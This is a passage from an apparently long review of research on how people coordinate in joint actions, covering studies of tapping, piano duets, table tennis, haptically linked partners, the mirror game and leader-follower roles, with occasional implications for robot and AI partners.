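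In each trial, the musicians tapped for ten seconds. When their rhythms conflicted, they synchronised less well in the first quarter of the trial, or about five taps, than in the second half. Musicians who shared a rhythm showed no such change. Heggli and colleagues suggest that the musicians with conflicting rhythms first kept to their own, noticed that this was hurting their timing, and then gave them up to follow each other.

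The effect was small. On the synchronisation index, where 1 is perfect, the median over whole trials was 0.962 when both musicians counted the straight rhythm, 0.955 when they counted different rhythms, and 0.949 when both counted the polyrhythm. Musicians with conflicting rhythms therefore did no worse overall than musicians who shared the harder polyrhythm.

The poor start may also have a simpler cause than conflicting expectations. Before tapping, the musicians heard a bar of clicks, 500 ms apart for the straight rhythm and 375 ms apart for the polyrhythm. In a conflicting trial, one musician could copy the interval between the clicks while the other had to work out a longer one. So they may have started at slightly different tempos and needed a few taps to correct the difference.

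Three of the pairs hardly seemed to adjust to each other, but they still stayed fairly well together. Five of these six musicians were drummers or percussionists. At a steady tempo, two people who keep time well enough can stay together for ten seconds without following or predicting each other much.

### Knowing the part but not the player

Musicians often know which notes a partner will play without knowing how the partner will play them. In *Knowing too little or too much*, Ragert, Schroeder and Keller (2013) studied the effects of knowing a partner's notes in 20 pianists, each of whom played with two strangers. Two weeks before each session, the pianists received the music for two duets. They practised both parts of one but only their own part of the other. In the laboratory, they recorded each duet six times without rehearsing together or seeing each other.

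Knowing the partner's part helped the pianists coordinate their body movements. When they had practised both parts, the movements of their heads and torsos were closely related from the first recording. When they had practised only their own, the relationship was weaker at first and grew stronger over the six recordings. Ragert and colleagues link these slower movements to musical phrases, whose boundaries a pianist can learn from the score.

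But the same knowledge seemed to make the pianists' timing less consistent. When they had practised both parts, the asynchronies between notes that should have coincided varied more, although they were no larger on average. Ragert and colleagues attribute this to mistaken predictions. A pianist who practises both parts alone learns the partner's part with her own small delays and accelerations. When she plays with a stranger, she expects the stranger to play as she would. Some of the stranger's notes come earlier than she expects and others later, so the asynchronies vary more without growing on average.

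This fits the earlier finding that pianists keep better time with recordings of themselves, since they are predicting a player who shares their style. It might also explain how a program with a perfect copy of the score could be a worse partner than one with no score. If the program learned how people usually play a passage, it could be confidently wrong about how a particular person will play it.

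The evidence for the harm is not strong. It comes from 14 pairs, after Ragert and colleagues excluded six from the analysis of the notes, and the harm appeared in only one of three measures of timing (p = 0.04). If a false forecast caused the harm, it should also have shrunk as the pianists got used to each other. Timing did become more consistent over the six recordings, but by about the same amount whether or not the pianists had practised both parts. The harm could also have arisen because pianists who had to learn two parts in the same two weeks spent less time on their own part.

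A strong expectation might also make someone respond less to what the partner does. Zhang and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which pianists rehearsed the partner's part and then heard small timing errors that conflicted with what they had learned. The pianists adjusted less to the partner in these cases, perhaps because they treated the unexpected sounds as unreliable. Adjusting less is sensible if the partner has made a slip, but unhelpful if the partner normally plays that way.

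### What good table tennis partners predict

Timing tasks make it hard to tell whether people are predicting their partner's actions or the results of their own. Putra and Kano (2026), in *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction*, tried to separate these with a form of table tennis. Players hit a ball against a wall so that it bounced back onto a table. They played alone and in turns with a partner, in either order, while glasses recorded where they looked. People look ahead to where they expect a ball to bounce, and if they are wrong, they make a second quick eye movement to correct their gaze.

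The final data came from 70 people in 64 pairs. Players returned the ball about 91% of the time alone and 85% of the time in pairs. Putra and Kano then divided the pairs by whether they did better or worse together than their individual scores predicted, so that two strong players wouldn't count as well coordinated just because they were strong.

A machine-learning program used 38 measurements to tell the two groups apart, most of them from the sessions in which people played alone. Two measurements were the most useful. Partners in the better pairs tended to be similar in how accurately they looked ahead to where the ball would hit the wall, and they made fewer gaze corrections on average. With only these two, the program classified 75% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 70% with all 38. Social closeness, age, height and gender contributed little.

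The 75% is probably a little too high. Putra and Kano chose the two measurements because they had worked well on the same 64 pairs. Some people also belonged to two pairs, so the program could be tested on a pair that included someone it had already learned about. And for people who played with a partner first, some of the similarity could come from playing together.

After hitting the ball, players in the better pairs looked more precisely than players in the worse pairs towards the place where it would bounce off the wall. When they were about to receive the ball, they predicted less precisely where it would land on the table. They did not seem to watch each other's shots more closely, yet they made fewer corrections in both roles and began their own swing earlier.

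Putra and Kano conclude that coordination depended less on predicting the partner in detail than on hitting shots with predictable results. They suggest that similar partners do well because each behaves as the other implicitly expects. This resembles the idea that people use their own motor system to predict others. The receivers' imprecise predictions fit that idea less well, because someone who could simulate a similar partner should be better at predicting where that partner's ball will land. If Putra and Kano are right, a robot might gain more from hitting the ball consistently than from building a detailed model of the person.

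They also estimated how much players relied on expectation and how much on what they had just seen. Their model treats the error in a player's gaze as a mixture:

expected gaze error = (1 − w) × prior expectation + w × recent evidence

The prior expectation comes from the player's errors when playing alone, and the recent evidence comes from the preceding shot. The weight on recent evidence, w, was 0.37 in the better pairs and 0.81 in the worse ones. Putra and Kano take this to mean that good partners rely more on internal models and less on incoming information.

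Another reading is that players in the better pairs could play much as they did alone because their partners disturbed them less. Steady rallies would then cause the low weight rather than result from it. The formula for w is also odd because it gives recent evidence more weight when that evidence is more variable. The usual rule for combining uncertain information does the opposite.

The main claim changed somewhat before publication. A 2025 preprint, *Alignment in Action Anticipation is Key to Successful Coordination*, linked success to similar predictive styles and reported that good partners were more alike in predicting both their own actions and each other's. A later version, *Alignment in Anticipation Drives Successful Coordination in Dynamic Interactive Tasks*, still attributed success mainly to similarity rather than to "general anticipatory ability". The published paper puts much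 more emphasis on players' predictions of their own shots. It also allows a larger role for ability, since one of its two best measurements is how few corrections the partners made on average.

The abstract of an August 2025 talk, *Decoding joint action success through eye movements* (2025), already stressed how well people predicted their own actions, so the new emphasis was not just a response to the journal's reviewers. But the *Peer Review File* shows that Putra and Kano added their three explicit hypotheses at the reviewers' request, when the results were already known. They had not preregistered the study, and had made no firm prediction about whether predicting oneself or one's partner would matter more. The finding about self-prediction is therefore best treated as promising but exploratory. A new experiment could test it by pairing people according to how they predict their own shots.

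## Do people model a partner's goals, effort and reliability?

The table tennis players seemed to coordinate well without predicting each other in much detail. Other experiments suggest that people sometimes work out a partner's goal, take the partner's effort into account, or learn how reliable the partner is. Most of these results also have simpler explanations. Which explanation is right matters for AI partners, because the simpler ones usually require less knowledge of the other person.

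### Partners joined by a hidden force

Ganesh, Takagi and colleagues (2014), in *Two is better than one*, physically connected pairs of people without telling them. Each person moved a robot handle under a table to keep a cursor on a moving target. Partners followed the same target on separate screens and couldn't see each other's hands. In half of the one-minute trials, the robots pulled the two hands towards each other as an elastic band would. The experimenters told participants only that outside forces would sometimes help and sometimes disturb them. Of the 54 people questioned afterwards, only two had realised what the forces were.

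People tracked the target more accurately when the band joined them to a partner, whether that partner was better or worse than they were. The improvement with a better partner isn't surprising, since a better partner pulls in roughly the right direction. Yet all the participants believed that the forces had made them less accurate.

The forces might have helped just by making people pay more attention or stiffen their arms. To check this, Ganesh and colleagues replayed the forces that an earlier pair had felt, and people became less accurate. They also attached the band to a recording of someone who had followed the same target alone. This helped people who were less accurate than the person in the recording, though not as much as a live partner did, and people who were more accurate did worse with it. At the same difference in skill, even a band tied directly to the target helped less than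 a fellow beginner did.

Unlike a recording, a live partner's hand gives way when someone pulls on it. Ganesh and colleagues concluded that people have implicit expectations about how a partner will react, even when they don't know that the forces they feel come from a partner. But two hands that give way to each other might track better for purely mechanical reasons.

Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017) tested this possibility by comparing simulations of four explanations with data from 18 people (*Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*).

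| Explanation | What each person tracks | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| No computation | The target, while the band pulls on their hand | The worse partner improves but the better one doesn't |
| Following the better partner | The partner's hand when it is nearer the target, and otherwise the target | Both get worse |
| Averaging | A weighted average of the target and the partner's hand | Both get worse |
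| Estimating the partner's target | A weighted average of the target they see and the target the partner seems to be aiming for | Both improve |

In the real pairs, both partners improved, so only the last explanation fits. Following or averaging probably fails because the partner's hand trails the target, so anyone who steers towards the hand falls behind too.

In the fourth model, a person estimates the partner's target in three steps. She first works out where the partner's hand is from the pull of the band and the position of her own hand. She then assumes that the partner is chasing the same target much as she does, and uses this assumption to learn how strongly the partner responds to being off target. Finally, she works backwards from the partner's movements to the point the partner is aiming for. This resembles Wolpert and colleagues' proposal that people use a forward model of themselves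 to predict others.

A worse partner can improve a person's estimates, but only if the person takes into account how much worse the partner is. Suppose Ann's estimates of the target's position are typically 2 cm off and Ben's are 4 cm off, and their errors are independent. If Ann gives her own estimate a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, her typical error falls to about 1.8 cm. If she weights them equally, it rises to about 2.2 cm.

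Takagi and colleagues then programmed a robot with the fourth model and connected 12 people to it. The participants improved about as much as people did with human partners, whether the robot was better than the average person, equally good or worse. The model is therefore good enough to run a helpful robot. The result is weaker evidence that people use the same method, because the study didn't test robots running the other three models.

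Results published a year later also counted against the model. In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, Takagi, Usai and colleagues (2018) had 14 pairs track a target with their wrists while connected by a soft, medium or hard band. With a harder band, the worse partner improved more. The better partner lost no accuracy but used more muscular effort than when working alone. A simulation in which the worse partner simply followed the better one again predicted that both would get worse, even though the results had looked consistent with that strategy.

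The 2017 model also fit the data poorly, predicting much the same improvement with every band and too little effort. It matched the data reasonably well only after Takagi and colleagues assumed that a softer band gives a noisier sense of the partner's target. They measured this extra noise by asking eight other people to track an invisible target by feel.

So estimating the partner's target is the best of the explanations they simulated, although it needed revising. The "goal" in these models is the point the partner is trying to reach at this instant, which is closer to a forecast of the next action than to knowledge of what the partner wants. If people in the 2014 experiment were estimating this point, they did so without knowing that their hands were connected.

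The benefit for the better partner may depend on the task. Mojtahedi, Fu and Santello (2017), in *On the Role of Physical Interaction on Performance of Object Manipulation*, found that when two people balanced an object together, only the one who did worse alone gained from the physical connection. A review, *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation* (2021), lists other possible reasons why a worse partner might help, such as the connection smoothing out erratic movements or the partners specialising in different roles.

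Researchers also disagree about whether people learn more from practising with a connected partner. Ganesh and colleagues found that they did in a task where the cursor moved at an 80-degree angle to the hand. *Haptic human–human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation* (2020) later reported the opposite. In *Haptic Connection to a Partner Enhances Motor Learning Retention in Older Adults* (2026), people who trained with a partner kept their improvement a week later but did not perform significantly better than people who trained alone.

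### Learning how a partner behaves

Partners who repeat a task can also learn about each other from one attempt to the next. De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational joint action*, built a model of this learning. Each player keeps a best guess of the partner's next action, x, and a variance, P, which measures how uncertain the guess is. After each attempt, the player makes a noisy observation of what the partner did, y, and updates the guess:

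new guess = retention × (old guess + gain × (observation − old guess))

x(t+1) = A·[x(t) + K(t)·(y(t) − x(t))]

Suppose Ann expects Ben's hand to pass 1 cm above the middle of the screen but sees it pass 3 cm above. With a gain K of 0.6, she moves her guess 60% of the way toward what she saw, to 2.2 cm. The retention A is the fraction of this guess that she carries over to the next attempt. If A is 0.99, her next guess is about 2.18 cm.

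The gain depends on how far she trusts her guess compared with her eyes. If S is the variance of the noise in her observations, and Q is how much she expects Ben to vary from one attempt to the next, then

K(t) = P(t) / (P(t) + S)

P(t+1) = A²·(1 − K(t))·P(t) + Q

This is a Kalman filter, a standard Bayesian method for combining a prediction with noisy evidence. The player then chooses a best response, meaning the action with the best expected outcome given what the partner will probably do. The model adds some randomness to this choice, and the randomness shrinks with practice.

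De Vicariis and colleagues first applied the model to the Stag Hunt, a game about trust. Two hunters can each catch a rabbit alone or catch a stag together. In this version, lower scores are better. A hunter scores 5 for a rabbit whatever the other hunter does, 1 for a shared stag, and 10 for going after the stag alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both hunt rabbits.

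The simulated hunters moved along a line with either a clear or a blurred view of where the partner had gone, and they expected the partner to be either predictable or erratic. The table shows which equilibrium they reached. The values in the two middle columns follow from the published settings once the hunters' guesses stop changing.

| Expected partner and view | Weight on the latest observation (K) | Lowest expected cost of hunting the stag | What the hunters did |
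|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, clear view | 0.62 | 1.4 | Both hunted the stag |
| Predictable, blurred view | 0.09 | 3.1 | Switched between stag and rabbits |
| Erratic, clear view | 0.99 | 23.7 | Both hunted rabbits |
| Erratic, blurred view | 0.62 | 37.1 | Both hunted rabbits |

Different beliefs about the partner therefore lead to different equilibria in the same game. De Vicariis and colleagues say this is partly because hunters who expect an erratic partner rely only on what they have just seen, which stops trust from building up. That can't be the whole explanation, since hunters in the first and last rows give the latest observation the same weight but end in opposite outcomes.

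The variance seems to matter more. Costs in the game grow with the square of the distance from the stag, so uncertainty about the partner adds 2.25 × P to the expected cost of hunting it. Once P is above about 1.8, that expected cost exceeds 5, and a hunter should choose the rabbit even if her best guess is that the partner is heading for the stag. An AI partner could intend to cooperate every time, and the person might still choose the rabbit because they couldn't tell how consistently it would cooperate.

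These simulations involved no people, but De Vicariis and colleagues studied pairs of people in a reaching task. Both people moved from the same starting point to the same end point while a virtual spring joined their hands. Each had to pass through a point along the way that only they could see, and both had to keep the spring's force low. The best solution was for both to pass through both points together.

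In the first version, one order of the points gave a much shorter path than the other. The model's estimates of the players' movements matched the real ones well, with an average R² of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). The experimenters also varied what players could sense of their partner, and the model's estimates reflected this, with less sensory noise for players who could see the partner's cursor, or an arrow showing the force, than for players who could only feel the spring.

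This fit doesn't show that the real players knew the partner's goal. The simulated players had no information about the partner's point and predicted only where the partner's hand would go, yet they gradually moved closer to that point, as the real players did. A player might also produce a similar pattern just by adjusting her path after each attempt so that the spring pulled less.

The second version made both orders equally good, so the partners also had to settle on one. Only 16 of 36 players learned to pass close to the partner's point, and extra visual information made no significant difference. Some pairs kept switching between the two orders. Others ignored each other, even though this took more physical effort.

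In the model, the players who learned had less sensory noise, but they also expected the partner to be more erratic and held on to their old guesses less. This is nearly the reverse of the Stag Hunt result, where cooperation depended on expecting a predictable partner. The difference makes some sense, because a player who is too sure of her guess won't notice that her partner has changed course. But the estimates for the players who didn't learn may be inaccurate, because their movements hardly varied between attempts.

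### Effort and involuntary corrections

People may take a partner's needs into account before they have time to decide to. Sullivan, Buggeln and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, which reports two experiments with 24 pairs each. Each pair controlled one cursor that was always halfway between the partners' hands. Each partner had to bring it into their own target, which was either narrow or so wide that sideways errors didn't matter. They could see both targets, and the experimenters told them that only their own counted.

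On some attempts, the cursor jumped 3 cm to one side. To measure the response, the robots sometimes restricted each person's hand to forward movement and recorded how hard the person pushed sideways. Earlier research had shown that pushes between 180 and 230 ms after a jump are involuntary.

Sullivan and colleagues compared the pushes with simulations in which each person tries to minimise

own cost + α × partner's cost

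Each person's cost includes missing the target and using energy. With α = 0, a person considers only her own cost, and with α = 1, she gives her partner's cost equal weight. The model that matched best had α = 0.5, and each person in it also knew how her partner would respond to the jump.

Two results support this model. First, people with a wide target pushed harder when the partner's target was narrow than when it was wide. They gained nothing from this, so they were spending energy to help. Second, people with a narrow target pushed less when the partner's target was also narrow, as if they expected the partner to do some of the work.

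The first result shows that people respond to the partner's goal, but not that they predict the partner. Someone could help by treating the partner's target as a second target of her own. Sullivan and colleagues did not simulate a person who considers the partner's cost but doesn't know how the partner will respond.

The second result is better evidence of prediction, because people who weren't predicting should push at least as hard with two narrow targets as with one. It appeared in the involuntary responses in the first experiment (p = 0.002). In the second experiment, where the targets jumped instead of the cursor, it appeared only in later responses. Sullivan and colleagues suggest this may be because people react more slowly to a moving target.

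Practice might also explain it. The target widths stayed the same for about 150 consecutive attempts, and in 40 of those the cursor or targets jumped and stayed displaced. If both partners pushed hard, they would overshoot, and each could learn to push less without representing the other's goal or effort. Changing the partner's target without warning would help to distinguish this adaptation from anticipation, since people would have no chance to adjust by trial and error.

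### A shared melody

A shared goal can also change which of a partner's features people respond to. In *Evidence for a dyadic motor plan in joint action*, Sacheli, Arcangeli and Paulesu (2018) had people take turns playing notes with a virtual partner, shown as a series of pictures of someone moving. Both players used a cube that made one note when pressed on the top and another when grasped by the sides.

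In the joint condition, a colour told participants which four-note melody to play with their partner, each playing every other note. In the other condition, the colour told them which two notes to play themselves, and the partner's notes were irrelevant. Participants saw the same pictures and had to make the same movements in both conditions.

When the partner's notes were irrelevant, people did slightly worse if the partner had just made a different movement from the one they had to make. Psychologists usually explain this as a tendency to imitate, which people have to suppress. This drop in performance disappeared when the person and the partner were playing a melody together.

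In a second experiment with 23 people, Sacheli and colleagues reversed the partner's notes in half of the attempts, so the movement that played a C for the participant played a G for the partner. They measured performance by dividing response time by accuracy, so a lower score is better. In the joint condition, the average score rose from 959 to 1,130 ms when the notes were reversed. In the other condition, it barely changed, at 881 and 877 ms.

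Sacheli and colleagues conclude that people who share a goal form a single "dyadic motor plan" that covers both partners' contributions, and use it to predict the note the partner's movement will make. This plan goes beyond ME + X because it includes what the partner has to do. The researchers suggest giving robots plans with the same structure.

But the partner's note was also the signal for participants to respond, so a note that didn't match the movement could have slowed them after they heard it, even if they hadn't predicted which note they would hear. They had a reason to listen to the partner's notes only when those notes belonged to their melody.

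### The joint Simon debate

Psychologists have had a similar long argument about whether people in the experiment with the pointing finger and the coloured ring represent their partner's task. In that experiment, a person who responds to one colour is affected by the finger's direction only if a partner responds to the other colour. This result is now called the joint Simon effect.

Dolk and colleagues found in 2013 that seating people next to a Japanese waving cat, a clock or a metronome produced a similar effect, so the partner doesn't need to have a task. On their account, a person alone with one button has no reason to think of it as the "right" button. Once something eye-catching happens on her left, thinking of her button as "right" helps her tell her own action apart from that event. A signal that points left or comes from the left then conflicts with her response, even though she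 represents nothing about what her neighbour is doing.

Physical cues can't fully explain the effect, however. In a 2008 experiment by Tsai and colleagues, people did the task with a partner they couldn't see. The effect appeared when they believed the partner was a person, but not when they believed it was a computer program. Supporters of the simpler account can reply that people take more care to separate their own actions from those of something similar to themselves. That may be true, but it makes the account harder to test, because the account now relies partly on beliefs about the partner instead of only on noise and movement.

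The waving cat result is a good reason for caution about Sacheli's melody study, because the shared goal there may mainly have directed people's attention. It is less of a problem for the second result from Sullivan and colleagues. If a narrow target on the partner's side had simply caught people's attention, it should have made them push harder, but they pushed less.

In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025) used a version of the melody task to compare human and computer partners. They scanned the brains of 24 people whose partner played a wrong note half the time. The same program produced both partners' notes, but participants saw either a human hand or a robotic piston. Participants lost a point for a wrong note only when they and their partner shared the melody.

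Musco and colleagues conclude that people monitor both a "human" and a computer partner more closely when they share a goal with it. Brain activity after an error differed between the two partners, but only when the goal was shared. People may have watched both partners more closely because the mistakes mattered to them, since errors lost points only in the shared-goal condition. People could give an AI partner the same attention even if it didn't look or move like a person.

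## Is it better for one partner to lead or for both to adapt?

Clear roles can reduce the work of predicting a partner. If Ann and Ben are carrying a table and Ann knows that Ben will follow her through the doorway, she can move much as she would alone and leave the predicting to him. Ben can also predict her movements more easily if she moves steadily instead of adjusting to him. But if Ann ignores Ben, she corrects none of the errors between them. Researchers have found that some tasks go better when one partner leads and others when both adapt.

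### The mirror game

In the mirror game, an exercise for actors and dancers, two people face each other and try to move as mirror images. *The mirror game as a paradigm* (Noy, Dekel and Alon, 2011) describes an experiment based on this game, in which each player slid a handle along a half-metre track. Noy's *The Mirror Game* gives a fuller account. Some players were expert improvisers, with more than ten years' experience as actors or musicians, and the others had no experience of improvising. Each pair played nine one-minute rounds, alternately with and without a designated leader. Their goal was to enjoy making synchronised, interesting movements.

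Experts stopped their movements closer together in time when they had no leader, and could synchronise to within 40 ms. Novices did better with a leader.

The followers' movements help explain the experts' result. A follower's hand wobbled around the leader's smooth path two or three times a second. Noy compares this to a dog that keeps overshooting as it chases a rabbit, because it reacts late to each turn. When experts played without a leader, the wobble sometimes disappeared from both players' movements while they stayed closely synchronised. These periods made up about 15% of the time and usually lasted 5 to 20 seconds. Novices almost never had them.

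Noy and colleagues modelled each player's movement as the sum of a reactive part and a predictive part. The reactive part corrects the current difference from the partner, while the predictive part learns and anticipates the partner's movement. When they linked two of these models, periods of smooth joint movement appeared whenever the reactive parts temporarily cancelled out. On this account, the players have stopped correcting each other because both expect the same movement.

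Anticipating a partner's movement may require less knowledge of the partner than it seems to. During the smooth periods, the movement often changed in a regular way, such as going back and forth at a gradually increasing speed. Someone could anticipate this by extending the recent pattern, as ADAM does with tempo. Novices may find it harder to decide what to do next. A leader makes that decision, which is a good reason to have one when neither partner knows where the movement is going.

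Brain recordings also suggest that followers do more of the monitoring. Ruuskanen, Avendano-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Action-related brain dynamics during leader–follower coordination*, recorded 16 pairs playing the mirror game with assigned roles. Activity in visual areas was more closely related to hand movements in followers than in leaders, which is consistent with followers relying more on what they see.

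### When partners have to move differently

In the mirror game, both players make the same movement, so they only need to match each other. Curioni, Vesper and colleagues (2019), in *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination*, designed a task in which matching could cause problems. Two people sat on opposite sides of a glass panel that showed two overlapping squares, one turned by 45 degrees. Each traced a square with a finger, and they tried to arrive simultaneously at the points where the squares crossed.

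Staying together was easy when the partners traced the same square, because both slowed down at the corners and sped up along the sides. When they traced different squares, one person was turning a corner while the other was moving along a straight side, so they had to change their natural speeds or cut the corners to stay together.

Curioni and colleagues ran three experiments with ten pairs in each. In one, neither partner had a role. In the other two, a leader kept to a tempo learned beforehand and a follower had to coordinate with the leader. One of these used a one-way mirror, so the follower could see the leader but not be seen.

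| Roles | Who could see the partner | Average asynchrony, same square (ms) | Average asynchrony, different squares (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 80 | 210 |
| Leader and follower | Both | 70 | 280 |
| Leader and follower | Only the follower | 77 | 220 |

With the same square, the arrangement made little difference. With different squares, pairs did significantly worse with assigned roles than without them if both partners could see each other. When the leader couldn't see the follower, pairs did about as well as those without roles.

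In pairs without roles, both people adjusted by slowing down on the straight sides and cutting the corners, and their timing improved over the session. When only the follower could see, the follower did all the adjusting, slowing down on the sides and speeding up at the corners. The leader moved the same way whichever square the follower was tracing.

When leaders and followers could see each other, followers cut corners but didn't consistently adjust their speed. Curioni and colleagues suggest that the followers expected the leaders to help coordinate because the leaders could see them. The leaders didn't help, because they were concentrating on their tempo. Seeing the followers may also have disturbed the leaders, who moved less predictably than they did behind the mirror.

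A false belief that the partner will adapt can be worse than no expectation about the partner, because under the two-partner rule a follower who expects help corrects too little. If two tappers each correct 0.4 of every asynchrony and one stops correcting, the other has to correct 0.8 to keep their timing as steady as it was. Sullivan's participants also seemed to correct less when their partner had a narrow target too, but in that case the partner really was helping.

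This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. It depends on the difference between 280 and 220 ms, and Curioni and colleagues compared each result with that of the pairs without roles but did not compare the two directly. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives p = 0.07 for that difference. The evidence that a leader behind a mirror is as good as mutual adaptation is also weak, as the researchers acknowledge. The data were only about 2.5 times as likely if the two arrangements were equally good as if they differed.

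The published speeds also contain an error. People took about 1.3 seconds to trace a 15 cm side, a speed of roughly 0.12 metres per second, but the paper gives average speeds of about 1.3 to 2.1. It also gives identical averages for pairs without roles and pairs with a leader behind the mirror. The paper's account of how people adjusted their speed is therefore less reliable than its asynchrony results.

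One-way viewing worked well here, although one-way hearing made people worse in Konvalinka's tapping experiment. Curioni and colleagues point out that a follower can watch a finger continuously, while a tap gives information only once per beat. The tappers also did well with a metronome, which never responded to them but was perfectly regular, so a leader can make up for being unresponsive by being easy to predict.

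A robot that visibly tracks a person but keeps to its own plan could mislead them, because they might reasonably assume that it will also adjust to them. Telling the person that it won't might help. Curioni and colleagues propose testing how followers behave when they have different beliefs about the leader's ability to adapt.

### Roles that nobody assigns

People also fall into roles without instructions. Richardson and colleagues had pairs of students each move a dot back and forth along one diagonal of a screen. The diagonals crossed in the middle, so the dots would collide if both people moved in a straight line at the same time. The partners stood back to back and could see only each other's dots. They earned a point for every 40 seconds without a collision, and a collision ended the attempt.

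In the University of Cincinnati's *Watch Where You're Going* (2015), the 11 pairs analyzed needed an average of 21 attempts to earn 15 points. Nearly all the pairs found the same solution, in which one person moved in a fairly straight line while the other curved around them. The person who curved also lagged slightly, by about a twelfth of a full back-and-forth movement. According to Curioni and colleagues' summary, this person was influenced more by their partner's movements than the partner was by theirs.

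The roles seem to need very little partner knowledge. Eiler, Kallen and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Dynamics of a Collision Avoidance Task*, describe a model of the task in which each dot swings along its own diagonal and a spring pulls it back if it strays. One force draws the two dots into the same rhythm, and another pushes each dot away from the other when they get close. The outcome depends on how strongly each dot is pushed:

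- With no push on either dot, both move in straight lines and collide.
- With an equal push on both, both curve and neither lags behind.
- With a much stronger push on one dot, that dot takes the detour and falls slightly behind.

Each simulated person responds only to the other dot's current position and speed, and doesn't predict where it will go. But the experimenters choose the strength of each push, so the model doesn't explain how a pair decides who takes the detour.

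Curioni and colleagues write that this task required a division of roles, but in the model, an equal push also avoids collisions because both partners curve a little. To see whether people would do this, Eiler and colleagues gave 16 new pairs a more forgiving version of the task. A collision set off a beep and added to the score, which the pairs had to keep low, but it didn't end the attempt.

The partners' paths were now straighter and more alike, although some pairs still divided the roles. The average lag fell from about 30 degrees of the cycle to about 5. Part of that fall could be an artefact if lags in opposite directions cancelled out when averaged across pairs, but the more similar paths also suggest a weaker division of roles. People seem to divide roles more sharply when mistakes have more serious consequences, perhaps because a clear division makes it less likely that both will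 swerve in the same direction.

In physical tasks, skill seems to influence who leads. *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement* defines the leader as the person who contributes more than half of the movement. In most pairs, the leader was the person who had been faster alone, and the pair's time was close to the leader's solo time. The more skilled partner also led in *Haptic Connection to a Partner Enhances Motor Learning Retention in Older Adults*. If people treat robots the same way, a robot that is better at the task may end up leading even if nobody intended it to.

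### Playing live or over a recording

An unresponsive partner is a bigger problem when musicians improvise. Setzler and Goldstone (2020), in *Coordination and Consonance Between Interacting, Improvising Musicians*, studied 28 professional jazz pianists who had never performed together. In some duets, two pianists improvised live. In others, one pianist improvised over a recording of someone from an earlier live duet. The pianists knew about both arrangements but weren't told which one they were in, and they had no agreed key, tempo or song.

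The pianists preferred playing live to playing over recordings. Of the 26 whose ratings Setzler and Goldstone compared, 21 rated the live music higher, 23 thought it was better coordinated, and 24 found it easier to coordinate. With recordings, the pianists felt they were in more of a supporting role.

Another 122 people, including 21 jazz musicians, listened to 30-second clips. They also enjoyed the live duets more and found them better coordinated, although they couldn't tell better than chance which clips were live.

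Setzler and Goldstone then compared the music from live and recorded duets. Live partners matched each other more closely in how many notes they played from moment to moment, and their notes were slightly better synchronised. Among notes within 100 ms of each other, the proportion with an asynchrony below any given value differed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

The researchers also measured how well the partners' notes fitted together harmonically. For example, C and B clash on their own, but if the other pianist adds E and G, the four notes form a stable chord. A measure of similarity would miss this coordination because the partners are playing different notes. Setzler and Goldstone therefore subtracted the average consonance (how stable the notes sound together) of the two separate parts from the consonance of the combined music. Live duets scored higher, but only by about 0.01 on a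 scale where a C major chord scores 0.65 and all twelve notes together score 0.09. The consonance of the combined music on its own didn't differ significantly.

These small differences may not explain the clear preference for live music. Listeners may have noticed something the measures didn't capture, such as one player taking up the other's idea.

The results also don't show that any fixed leader would make the music worse. The recorded pianist had been responding to someone the new partner couldn't hear, and might have left a gap for that person or followed them into a new key. Such a recording doesn't respond to the new partner and isn't easy to predict, whereas a leader who traces a square at a practised tempo is predictable. A fairer test of leadership would compare live duets with recordings of pianists who had been told to lead.

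### Whose sound is it?

Assigned roles did help in a recent experiment with sound. In *Lateralised neural mechanisms facilitate auditory self-other distinction and coordination in human dyads* (Varlet, Lenc and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs sat back to back and improvised with continuous tones. Each person pressed harder on a sensor to make their tone brighter. In this sound version of the mirror game, partners had to vary the brightness in original ways while staying synchronised. Both people heard both tones through earphones.

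In some trials, one person led and the other followed, while in others they had no roles. The tones had either the same pitch or clearly different pitches (200 and 500 Hz). Varlet and colleagues measured synchronisation as coherence, which runs from 0 (no relationship between the partners' changes) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

| | Same pitch | Different pitches |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned roles | 0.071 | 0.088 |
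| Leader and follower | 0.092 | 0.118 |

(The paper prints the first value as 0.708, but its confidence interval runs from 0.060 to 0.082.)

Roles and distinct pitches each improved coherence by a similar amount, and pairs did best with both. Varlet and colleagues attribute this to sounds mixing before they reach the ear. When two similar tones change together, people have trouble telling which changes are their own. Different pitches make the tones easier to tell apart, and with a role, each person knows which tone to listen to.

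The researchers made each tone's volume pulse at its own rate, 33 or 47 times a second, and looked for the same rates in the brain's electrical activity. Leaders' brains tracked their own tone more strongly than followers' brains tracked theirs, while followers' brains tracked the partner's tone more strongly than leaders' brains did. Leaders also pressed harder, which made their tones brighter and easier to hear, but this didn't fully explain why they tracked their own tone better. The evidence that roles mattered beyond brightness was weaker for the partner's tone (p = 0.07).

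The choice of measure may have favoured the leader and follower. Coherence is high whenever one person's changes relate consistently to the other's, even if one always comes later. A follower who trails by a steady 200 ms can therefore score well, while partners who keep swapping the lead score worse because the delay keeps reversing. Noy and colleagues measured how far apart the players stopped, which counts any delay as an error. Pairs with a leader might score lower in the sound task on that measure.

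Varlet and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar visual task in 2020, where people coordinated better without assigned roles. They suggest that vision and hearing differ here because two moving hands don't blend together as two tones do. For an AI that makes music with people, a distinct sound is an easy improvement to try because it requires no knowledge of the person.

### Who sets the tempo?

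"Leader" can mean several things. In work on carrying objects, *Understanding human co-manipulation via motion and haptic information* defines the leader as the partner who determines the object's motion because they know the goal, while some other researchers define the leader as the stiffer partner. For keeping time, leadership can be measured as influence share, the fraction of the joint outcome (here the common tempo) that one partner determines. The term and the derivation below are this reference's own.

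Take two partners who use only phase correction. The first prefers an interval T1 and corrects a fraction a of each asynchrony, and the second prefers T2 and corrects b. As before, the asynchrony A is positive when the first partner is late. Leaving out noise,

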